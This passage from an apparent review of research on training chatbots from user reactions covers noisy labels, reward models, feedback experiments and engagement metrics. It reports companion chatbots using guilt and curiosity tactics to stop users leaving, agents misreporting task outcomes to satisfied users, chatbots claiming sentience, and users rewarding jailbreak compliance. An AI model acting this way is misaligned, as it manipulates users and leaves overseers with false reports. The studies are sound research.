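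Other recent methods don't model why labels are wrong. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes a way to learn how much weight to give each example, guided by a second training objective. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tests a loss designed to withstand differences between the training labels and people's true preferences. In tests with an AI judge, this loss generally did worse than competing methods when there was little noise and better when there was a lot, so a developer who doesn't know how noisy the labels are can't easily tell whether it would help or hurt. *Users as Annotators* instead describes an attempt to filter out bad labels before training.

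All of these methods can treat an unusual preference as an error. Suppose most tenants choose long answers and a few consistently choose short ones. A method that reverses or discounts surprising labels might override the choices of those few tenants, which would be right if they had misread the answers but not if they prefer short ones.

### When people disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but isn't available to the reward model. This could be a momentary mistake, or the person's income, purpose or instructions. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from students, most of whom come from well-off families. These students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Although no one makes a labelling mistake, the chatbot learns to mention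 the grant less. Most users gain a little, but the students who need the grant may lose a great deal.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled labels may not even give the majority what it wants. The next table uses numbers from one of their proofs, adapted to the deposit dispute. The chatbot could give tenants a letter to send to the landlord, an explanation of the law, or the phone number of an advice line. Each number is the value of one answer to one group of users.

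| Share of users | Letter | Explanation | Phone number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 60% | 65% | 25% |

The letter beats each of the other answers in 60% of comparisons. The explanation loses to the letter but beats the phone number 90% of the time, so its average win rate is higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data and every pair of answers compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by average win rate, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. The reward model will therefore put the explanation first, although most users prefer the letter and the letter is worth more on average.

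If the company removed the phone number from the comparisons, the letter would win. So the chatbot's behaviour can depend on which weak alternatives happened to be in the data. People can also gain under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences, for example by ranking their favourite's closest rival last.

Changing the training method can't fully solve this, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. If half of users prefer A to B and half prefer B to A, the labels look the same whether A's supporters care three times as much as B's or the other way round. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always find the answer with the highest average value.

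What they propose instead is to detect disagreement. In distributional preference learning, the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and calculates the probability that a person prefers A to B as:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Φ, like σ, turns any number into a probability. A large s means people's judgements of an answer vary for reasons the model has no information about. The researchers summarize this for a whole dataset with r², the share of the variation in scores that differences between the answers explain.

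The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some labels record which answer is more helpful and others which is less harmful. The standard the labellers had used could be inferred from the requests, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite standard. The r² was 0.89 with helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 with harmlessness labels alone. It fell to 0.53 when the two were mixed, so the method had detected the conflict without being given any information about it.

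The extra information can also change which answers get high scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels scored the harmful response higher in 25% of the pairs. Another version of their method, which predicts the probability of each of ten possible scores, gave the harmful response a higher average score in 32%. When they judged each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores instead, the harmful response came out ahead in 13%. The model's accuracy at recognising helpful answers was 66%, compared with the ordinary model's 68%.

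This caution suits cases where one side of the disagreement is worried about serious harm. It would suit the Pell Grant example less well, because information that is very valuable to a few students and slightly annoying to the rest would get widely varying scores, and a cautious system might avoid it even more. The method can show that people's judgements differ, but someone still has to find out whether they differ because of error or disagreement, and then decide whose preference should count.

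### Choices from options the user never saw

Clicks, edits and silence don't look like comparisons, but they can be modelled as choices. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat almost any human behaviour as a roughly sensible choice from a set of options. To use their approach, a developer has to specify what else the person could have done and what each option would have led to. The probability that the person chooses option c is then:

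P(c) = exp(k × r(c)) / Σ exp(k × r(c′))

Here r(c) is the value of what option c leads to, the sum covers all the options c′, and k measures how reliably people choose the best one. With two options and k = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. When k is 0, people choose at random.

One of their examples is a robot with an off switch. If a person watching the robot presses the switch, that suggests they would rather it stopped. If they do nothing, that suggests they prefer what it was about to do. Silence is a choice here, and evidence of approval, because the person is watching and could easily press the switch. But the tenant who closed the app on Monday may not have thought of the rating buttons.

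Jeon and colleagues warn that developers may wrongly guess which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

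The same could happen with a chatbot that writes two drafts of a letter and places one below the edge of the screen. Suppose the company assumes that one draft is better by one point, but starts out with no idea which. If a user sees both and chooses the upper one, the probability that the upper draft is better rises from 50% to 73%. If the user sees only the upper one, the probability should stay at 50%. After ten users who saw only the upper draft choose it, a company that wrongly assumes they saw both will put the odds that the upper draft is better at about 22,000 to 1, when they should still be even.

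Freedman and colleagues measured the effects of such mistakes in simulated grid worlds, where a learner watches a person choose a route and tries to infer what the person values. The researchers introduced five kinds of error into the learner's list of routes the person could take. In at least half of the runs with each kind of error, the learner performed as well as it would have with the correct list. But one kind led to average losses about nine times as large as the next worst. In this kind, the best route on the learner's list was not open to the person, who also had options that the learner didn't know about.

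In one such case, the person had only two routes to choose from, both long and through lava, and chose the slightly better one. The learner's list of options also included shorter, safer routes, so it inferred that the person wanted a long walk through lava. A chatbot could make a similar mistake if a user picked the better of two rambling letters but the log wrongly listed concise drafts as the alternatives.

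Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because this makes the worst case less likely. That advice wouldn't have helped with the peanuts, where the robot's list was already too long. A chatbot company can do better by recording which answers were on the screen and for how long, but it still won't know which ones the user read.

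## Whether users' reactions improve a model

Good labels are useful only if a model trained on them gives better answers. Comparing the model before and after training can't settle this, because further training on well-chosen answers tends to raise scores no matter who chose them. It is fairer to compare the model with a second one that went through the same training without the users' reactions.

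### One round of training

Jin and colleagues made this comparison in September 2025 for an approach they call Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. They kept English WildChat conversations from people who had 3 to 100 of them, and used a language model to summarise each person's apparent preferences in up to five points. They then used two methods to make preference pairs.

User-guided rewrites start from messages that repeat a request and indicate what was wrong, such as "i said 2000 + word" from someone who wanted a longer essay. The model revises its answer, and the revision becomes the preferred answer in the training pair. For user-based rewards, the model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model that also receives the summary of the user's preferences picks the best and the worst. This method can use conversations in which the user never commented on an answer, but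 it replaces the missing reaction with the reward model's ranking.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. In the user test, OpenAI's o3 compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original answer, taking the user's preferences into account. The user test score is the share of comparisons the new answer won. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are standard tests of chatbot answers.

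| Training | User test | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites made without the user's comment | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by the comment | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Rewards that ignore the user's history | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Rewards based on the user's history | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Training with users' comments added 5.7 points on the user test but only 0.5 and 1.2 on the standard tests. Training with users' histories added 3.4 points on the user test and changed the other scores by less than a point. This makes sense if reactions mainly show what particular people like, since the standard tests don't involve a particular user. In a separate study, ten people preferred the trained models' answers to the original Llama's 73% and 74% of the time, but they did not compare these answers with those of models trained without comments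 or histories.

Much of the improvement probably came from the reward model. Jin and colleagues used it to discard rewrites that scored lower than the original answer, along with pairs that looked low in quality. Without this filtering, guided rewrites gained only 2.5 points on the user test and 3.3 on the standard tests, instead of about 23 and 18. The researchers also replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's to avoid training on ChatGPT's text, so some users' complaints concerned mistakes that Llama may not have made.

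The approach also raised Llama's average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but that experiment involved no real users. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems, in which human annotators had marked the wrong steps, and simulated a user who pointed out the first mistake. A student who needs help with a problem often can't find that mistake. The researchers didn't report a score for a model trained on rewrites made without these comments.

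*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* reports smaller gains from training on real conversations with the method that learns directly from the next message. After training on 14,000 conversations selected because they contained feedback, an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and improved by 0.8 to 2.5 points on four other measures. When trained instead on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, it gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lost 0.6 points on difficult mathematics and coding requests.

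That method was supposed to learn almost nothing from an unrelated next message, and it mostly worked that way in the examples the researchers inspected. Occasionally, though, a change of subject counted slightly in favour of the earlier answer, so a request for soup could still reinforce the deposit advice a little.

### Complaints that help on one test and hurt on another

A user who complains shows which request the model handled badly, and often says what was wrong. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested the value of both kinds of information in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They used GPT-4o-mini to find complaints in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and to write new answers, either from the request alone or from the request and the complaint. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models to imitate the new answers, using 20,000 conversations for each version. The table shows the results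 for one of the models, Vicuna, trained on WildChat.

| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Random requests, answered afresh | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Requests that drew complaints, answered afresh | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Requests that drew complaints, answered using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint gave the best score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and the worst on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests. Across both models and both datasets, it beat answering afresh in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench and lost all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that detailed requests leave less to guess, so a model trained to anticipate unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely.

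Some of the noise came from GPT-4o-mini, the model used to look for complaints. In hand-annotated conversations, only 61% of the messages it flagged as feedback were feedback, and it found only 36% of the actual feedback. The experiment therefore tested training on a poor record of what users had said.

Requests that earned praise were slightly more toxic on average than other requests. When the researchers read them, they found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these were jailbreak attempts, and the praise encouraged the model to continue. These users did approve of the answers, so labelling their reactions more accurately would not help. The developer has to decide not to train on their approval, just as WildReward's developers had to correct for complaints about justified refusals.

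### When the evaluator misses the correction

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) that feedback has looked weak because AI judges fail to recognise the improvements it brings. They had a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, revise faulty answers with and without feedback.

For 2,000 of the tests, researchers inserted an error into a good answer, for example by reversing cause and effect, and generated a comment that explained how to fix it. The comment raised the share of errors the large model fixed from 86% to 96%, and the small model's share from 49% to 81%. In a smaller sample, the comment "wrong" alone raised the large model's share to 90% and the small model's to 60%. This suggests that a thumbs-down has some value even though it doesn't say what to change.

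They also took 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations. The large model's revisions resolved 89% of the users' complaints when it had the feedback and 70% when it didn't. For the small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. But when a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions without being shown the feedback, it usually preferred the one made without feedback.

When only the revision made with feedback resolved the complaint, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that feedback led to more substantive changes, while revisions made without it more often improved the style, which the judge seems to have favoured.

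This could explain some of the disappointing results, because Liu and colleagues also relied on AI judges. However, they used a reward model to compare new answers directly, and even when given the complaint, it ranked the answer written with the complaint's help higher only 48% of the time. A general bias against feedback also doesn't explain why the same kind of judge scored those answers higher on MT-Bench and lower on WildBench.

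The evidence from real conversations also depends on an unreliable AI judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed the judge each complaint and asked whether the revision addressed it, so a revision that obeyed a mistaken user could pass. They checked the judge against human annotators using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. κ was 0.81 on the planted errors but only 0.24 on real conversations. If the judge and the annotators each said "resolved" half the time, they would have agreed in about 90% and 62% of cases, respectively.

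Many of the real cases classified as decisive may therefore have been misclassified. For the large model, the comparing judge chose the revision made with feedback in 32.5% of all real cases and 34% of the decisive ones, so its choice hardly depended on whether that revision alone had resolved the complaint. The judge may have failed to notice real corrections, or the "resolved" labels may have been too noisy to identify them. The planted errors give better evidence that the judge overlooked corrections. In the decisive cases with planted errors, it missed the correct revision 45% of the time for the large model, but only 19% of the time for the small model, whose leftover mistakes were probably easier to spot.

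The study involved no training. Its authors expect the results to carry over to training, but a comment that helps a model fix one answer may not improve its later answers.

### What one user wants and what everyone needs

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used only feedback that would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. Their AI filter classified 47.9% of the feedback this way. As an example of feedback to exclude, they describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The comment is useful for that user, but a model trained on it might start giving everyone vegan recipes.

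In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each feedback message into separate points and checked whether every good answer to the original request would have to satisfy each one. In WildFB, the dataset built for WildReward, only about 19% of the points passed this test, while 43% were optional refinements and 38% gave no reliable direction for improvement.

The method trains one small add-on to the model on necessary corrections and a second to judge whether an optional refinement suits the current request. After training on real feedback, a 14-billion-parameter model gained 3.8 points on an instruction-following test and 2.5 on AlpacaEval 2. Training the model's default behaviour on both corrections and refinements lowered its score on each test by about two points compared with the full method. This supports keeping the two separate, though the gains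 are modest.

Li and colleagues also compared real feedback with comments from simulated users. They counted a comment as fully usable if it was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Simulated users gave such feedback on 97% of tasks, and real users on 50%. Matching the two groups by kind of task barely narrowed the gap, so experiments with simulated users probably make learning from reactions look easier than it is.

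### Training every night

When a company trains a model on each day's reactions, it changes the answers that users react to the next day. Most tests of repeated training use simulated users who state clearly what they want. Li and colleagues trained a model for two rounds, and it improved in both. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, a model learned three compatible preferences one after another over 1,500 interactions without losing the earlier ones.

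Kongsilp's study of nightly training, described earlier, was a longer and harder test, with 127 runs, the longest lasting a year. In the shopping experiments, a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 purchases a day. Its nightly training also reused attempts chosen on recent days. Each run was scored out of 100 on 50 shopping tasks that the model never trained on.

The first experiment compared five ways of choosing lessons.

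| Who chose the lessons | Based on | Average score after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark | Whether the purchase matched the request | 63 |
| A fixed rule | The simulated user's verdict, never misread | 42 |
| The model | Its own record of the attempt | 27 |
| The model | The same record and the user's words | 23 |
| Nobody, so no training | Nothing | 14 |

Kongsilp continued training the model on its own judgements for a year, using the version that also received the user's words. Its five runs peaked at an average of 52 around day 6, fell back to their starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5. A run trained on the true outcomes ended at 61. Scores also declined with four different designs for the trainable part of the model. The fixed rule never accepted a failure, but it found at most seven lessons per run, and two of its five runs barely improved.

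### Thanks for trying

Kongsilp then used the separate reaction reader to select the lessons. This reader stayed fixed during each run, so the shopping model could not gradually loosen the standard it was judged by. The table compares the three versions of the reaction reader.

| Reader | How it decided | Simulated user | Scores of the five runs after 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Scored the reaction, using WildFB's labels | Blunt | Four at 34–59, one at 6 |
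| Second | Scored the reaction, using a larger model's labels | Often polite or vague | Two at 55 and 57, three at 0–3 |
| Third | First asked whether the reaction was a clear verdict | Often polite or vague | Four at 53–60, one at 0 |

The three runs that collapsed with the second reader all collapsed after a single night. In one, a user asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model gave up without buying anything. The user replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this its top score. Each of the three runs had learned from one to three such conversations.

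A few mistakes could do this much damage because the model had few other lessons. Across the experiments with all three readers, seven of the 20 runs learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never received a lesson. Among all 97 shopping runs that learned something in their first two weeks, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). Kongsilp points out that this correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed has only failures to learn from.

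On reactions recorded in the earlier runs, the third reader wrongly classified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second reader. But it recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%. One run still collapsed, after learning from a single give-up on the first night.

The other four runs fell from 53–60 on day 14 to 36–44 on day 30 and 9–22 on day 60. They received about two lessons a day, compared with at least 20 for runs trained on the true outcomes, and at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. The shortage of lessons is an obvious possible cause, but Kongsilp leaves the question open because runs with even fewer lessons had kept their gains for two weeks in an earlier experiment. Limiting a run to two correct lessons a day would test whether the shortage caused the decline.

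The third reader also ignored some good evidence. About 20% of the time, whatever the outcome, Kongsilp's simulated user gave no response at all, so that kind of silence carried almost no information. But the user moved on to another request without comment only after a purchase that was mostly or exactly right, so treating the next request as approval would have been a good rule in this simulation. Real users may behave quite differently, as the tenant did.

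Wrong feedback does not always do this much harm. In a test reported in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), an AI agent's score rose from 21.3 to 29.0 over 320 tasks even though 80% of simulated users' comments were deliberately misleading. However, the numerical ratings that accompanied the comments remained accurate. The method withstood the misleading comments largely because it could improve without them; a version that learned without the feedback reached 28.2.

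### Customers who cannot see the result

In the shopping experiments, the simulated user always knew what the model had bought. Kongsilp's last experiment used a customer-service test in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. Gemini 3 Flash played the customers, and the third reader judged how each conversation ended.

One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said, "That is all I needed." The reader correctly recognised this as sincere approval, so the failed attempt became a lesson. About 80% of the lessons in these runs were failed attempts that customers had thanked the agent for.

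This differs from the politeness problem. The shopper who gave up on the loafers had not approved of anything, and a better method of interpreting reactions could detect that. The airline customer did approve, because they believed the flights were cancelled, and no method of interpreting reactions can recover information the user never had.

When trained on customers' reactions, the larger model (1.7 billion parameters) fell from completing 23% of the test tasks to 4% over 30 days. Failures that customers thanked it for can't explain the whole decline, because the same model trained only on true successes also fell, from 23% to 13%. About three-quarters of those successes came from airline tasks, and the model got better at those while getting worse at others. With only three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The difference is clearer on airline tasks,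 where all three runs trained on true successes completed 35% by the end, while those trained on customers' reactions averaged 2%. The smaller model learned very little from reactions, and finished with a slightly higher score than the same model trained on true successes.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate websites for simulated users with different personalities, suggests that this problem goes beyond one simulation. The users considered 56% of 800 failed actions done when the agent delivered its result, but only 27% after a check of what had happened on the site. In some of these cases, the agent had correctly stopped at the user's request, which still counted as a failure against the original instruction. In others, the agent had misreported the outcome, and those users were more satisfied.

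### What the collapse involved

Kongsilp's results are a warning about repeated training, but they can't show how likely a large chatbot is to collapse. The models tested had 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, and a larger model might judge its own work better. A commercial service would also collect far more than a few lessons a night, so one misread thank-you would have much less influence. The larger volume wouldn't protect the service from reactions that are misleading in the same way across many users.

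The skill that the shopping model gained and lost, completing a purchase, was also very simple. Before training, the model bought something in 19% of the test tasks and usually ran out of steps in the rest. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, it bought something 99% of the time, though its purchases matched the requests no better than before. In the runs that collapsed, it bought something only 4% of the time, as one would expect after training on attempts that ended without a purchase. The ability to give sound legal advice might decline more slowly and be harder to measure.

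All the users were invented. Kongsilp decided how often the shoppers would give up politely, and Gemini wrote their words. Kongsilp built the third reader after seeing the second one fail, and its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the loafers reply. The customer-service test was more independent because Kongsilp hadn't designed its customers, but it didn't include a run without training for comparison.

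Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, and suggests that later events, such as a returned purchase or a cancelled booking, could reveal failures the user missed. A shop would have records of these events. But a tenant might thank a chatbot for its advice and discover weeks later that the landlord's lawyer disagrees with it, and nothing in the chatbot's log would connect the thanks to the later disagreement.

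## Continued use as evidence of what people want

Companies can also look at whether people keep using the service, which doesn't require anyone to judge a particular answer. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people want from what they choose. If the tenant comes back on Tuesday, and on most days for the next year, it seems reasonable to conclude that the chatbot is doing them some good.

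### The case for trusting choices

Users know what they were trying to do, what else they could have done with the time and whether the result was any good. The company knows very little of this. Even a free chatbot takes time to use, and subscribers also pay every month, so people who get nothing in return have a reason to stop. Answering a survey takes almost no time or effort, and people can say they want serious journalism without ever having to read it.

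Regular users have had many chances to discover that an app was a poor choice. Someone may try it because of an advertisement, but a person opening it for the hundredth time has a fairly good idea of what they will get. If a company decides that its users are wrong to come back, it has to rely on some other view of what is good for them, which may be worse than theirs.

Continued use is evidence of what people want only if they know what they are getting, have a reasonable alternative, and would stand by their choice if they thought about it. The airline customers who thanked an agent for cancelling flights it hadn't cancelled didn't know what they were getting, and the man on Hume's ship had no reasonable alternative. Even when all three conditions are met, continued use doesn't give the company permission to train on what people type.

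### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study choices that people make but would not endorse. They describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Like this host, the company in their model wants only to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

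Each user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if an item appeals to it, the user goes straight to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, based partly on how long the impulsive self is likely to stay.

Kleinberg and colleagues measure the user's welfare by the reflective self's gains. Each item is worth v to it on average, and the time spent on the item would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but each item has a probability p of drawing the impulsive self on to another. On average:

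session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the reflective self wanted, and the second covers the items after it wanted to stop. The user stays away if the net value would be negative. The table shows the results for v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
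| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| Much harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| As hard as users will tolerate | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Harder still | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 (users stay away) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

If sessions grow from 10 items to 14, the value to users may have risen from 5 to 7 or fallen from 5 to 1, and session length alone can't show which. If a company kept making its content harder to put down, sessions would lengthen until users suddenly quit. Sessions would be longest just before then, when users were gaining nothing from them.

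In this model, tempting content can also be more valuable to the reflective self, in which case longer sessions and greater benefit can go together for a while. It is also debatable whether the reflective self's judgment should always take priority. A person who enjoys an evening of silly videos may call it a waste the next morning mainly because they think they ought to.

In the model, return visits are better evidence of what people want than long sessions, because the user's reflective self decides whether to open the app. A return shows that the user expects to gain something, though not how much. This holds only if people correctly predict what a visit will be worth and are free to stay away.

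### What Twitter users said about their timelines

Twitter, now X, lets users choose between two timelines. One ranks posts by how likely the user is to engage with them, for example by replying or by lingering for at least two minutes. The other shows the latest posts from accounts the user follows. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether people also preferred the posts that this ranking selected.

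Researchers collected the first ten tweets from each timeline for 806 American users, using a browser extension that hid the page while it collected them. Participants then answered questions about the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see others like them.

Overall, users preferred the tweets from the engagement ranking, but only by 0.06 standard deviations, a very small difference relative to how much the ratings varied. Among political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets in the engagement timeline were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and an angry reply counts as engagement just as a friendly one does.

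Ratings of single tweets may miss part of what people enjoy about a timeline, such as knowing what everyone is arguing about. Still, if people were staying longer mainly because they liked the tweets better, the difference would probably be larger than 0.06.

### Phone limits and collective traps

Return visits may depend on habit as well as judgement. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this in *Digital Addiction* (2021) by giving people ways to change their future use. They recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

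Some participants could set daily limits on their own future app use. They weren't paid to do so, and anyone happy with their current use could ignore the option. The group offered this option used the apps 16% less on average over 12 weeks. Other participants were paid to cut their use for three weeks, and cut it by 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes a day less.

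The lasting effect suggests that the apps are habit-forming, and other evidence from the experiment suggests that people pay too little attention to this when deciding how much to use them. If so, today's visit is partly a result of last week's visits, which makes it weaker evidence of a considered choice. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That is a large share, but self-control problems don't explain the other 69%.

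People can also have perfect self-control and still wish that a service didn't exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) asked college students how much they would have to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, with real money at stake. In a 2023 version of the paper, users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if other students stayed. Economists would normally treat these sums as the value of the apps to their users.

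The researchers then asked about an arrangement in which other students would leave too. On average, users would have paid $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram. Much of the $59 therefore seems to be compensation for being left out, which happens only because other people use the app. The students chose sensibly when they stayed, but their continued use was a poor guide to whether TikTok made them better off.

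Chatbots seem less likely to create this kind of trap. The tenant misses little if their friends use a chatbot and they don't. But a student whose classmates all use one for their essays may be more like the TikTok users.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what these chatbots do when a user tries to leave. They had a language model play the user in six popular apps, chatting for four exchanges and then saying goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app.

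In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used tactics such as guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user from leaving. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, used no such tactics in its replies, so they are avoidable in companion chatbots.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received one of six replies. When the chatbot simply said goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Even when it pretended to grab the user's arm, people stayed for 63 seconds.

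In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply made participants more curious than a plain goodbye did, but it didn't make them expect more enjoyment from continuing. The researchers also read 250 of the continued conversations from the first experiment. In about three-quarters of them, the user said again that they wanted to leave. Many users were being polite to the chatbot, and some were annoyed. A labelling rule that counted any reply as a success, like one of the rules tested on BlenderBot, would have rewarded the chatbot in all of these conversations.

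An app can manipulate people without making them more inclined to quit, so the problem may not show up in the company's figures. The researchers showed each of 1,137 people one of the exchanges and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 46 for a neutral goodbye and 74 for the grabbed arm, but only 43 for "one more thing", the tactic that was best at keeping people in the conversation.

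Reading a short exchange is a weak test of what people would do after months with an app. Making someone curious and keeping them for an extra 80 seconds does little harm in itself, but the experiments don't show what happens when a companion does this every evening.

Some long conversations are worrying. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that when either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Conversations also tended to be longer when the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These messages may not have caused the extra length, because people who are already absorbed may be more likely to have such exchanges. But training that rewards long conversations could make such messages more common.

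### Wanting more and liking it less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed people for longer. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They created these versions by adjusting the model's internal activity directly instead of giving it written instructions. Participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

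After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. They rated the two kinds about equally helpful throughout. Yet people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended. By the end of the month, they were also about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, but their emotional and social health was no better.

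For 45% of participants, liking and wanting rose together, but for 23%, wanting rose while liking fell. Kirk and colleagues estimate that relationship-seeking versions put one extra person in 23 into the second group. They measured wanting by sadness at the end of conversations. This sadness rose mostly in the last week, so part of the increase may have been ordinary sadness about losing access soon. The researchers also scheduled the conversations, so the study can't show how often participants would have come back on their own initiative.

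*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier trial at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and recorded how much they chose to use it beyond that. Those who used it more were lonelier at the end, saw other people less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for where they had started on these measures.

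The researchers did not assign the amount of use at random, so people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to ChatGPT more. They did randomly assign people to text or a voice. People with the most engaging voice used ChatGPT for about six minutes a day, compared with about four for text users. Yet at the same amount of use, they were slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text users. Time spent with a chatbot is an unreliable sign of either harm or benefit.

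Later research is also mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that people who continued to use companions heavily had slightly lower well-being later. But *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which companions temporarily relieved loneliness, and a six-week study in which students assigned a wellness companion had better well-being at the end than students without one. A lonely person may return to a companion because it helps, but the company's log of that person's use can look the same as its log for someone who wants the companion more and likes it less.

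### Daily users as a goal

OpenAI has publicly rejected time spent as a measure of success. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published after an update had made ChatGPT too agreeable, says that the company cares more about whether people did what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a good sign. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) repeats that the company does not optimize for time spent.

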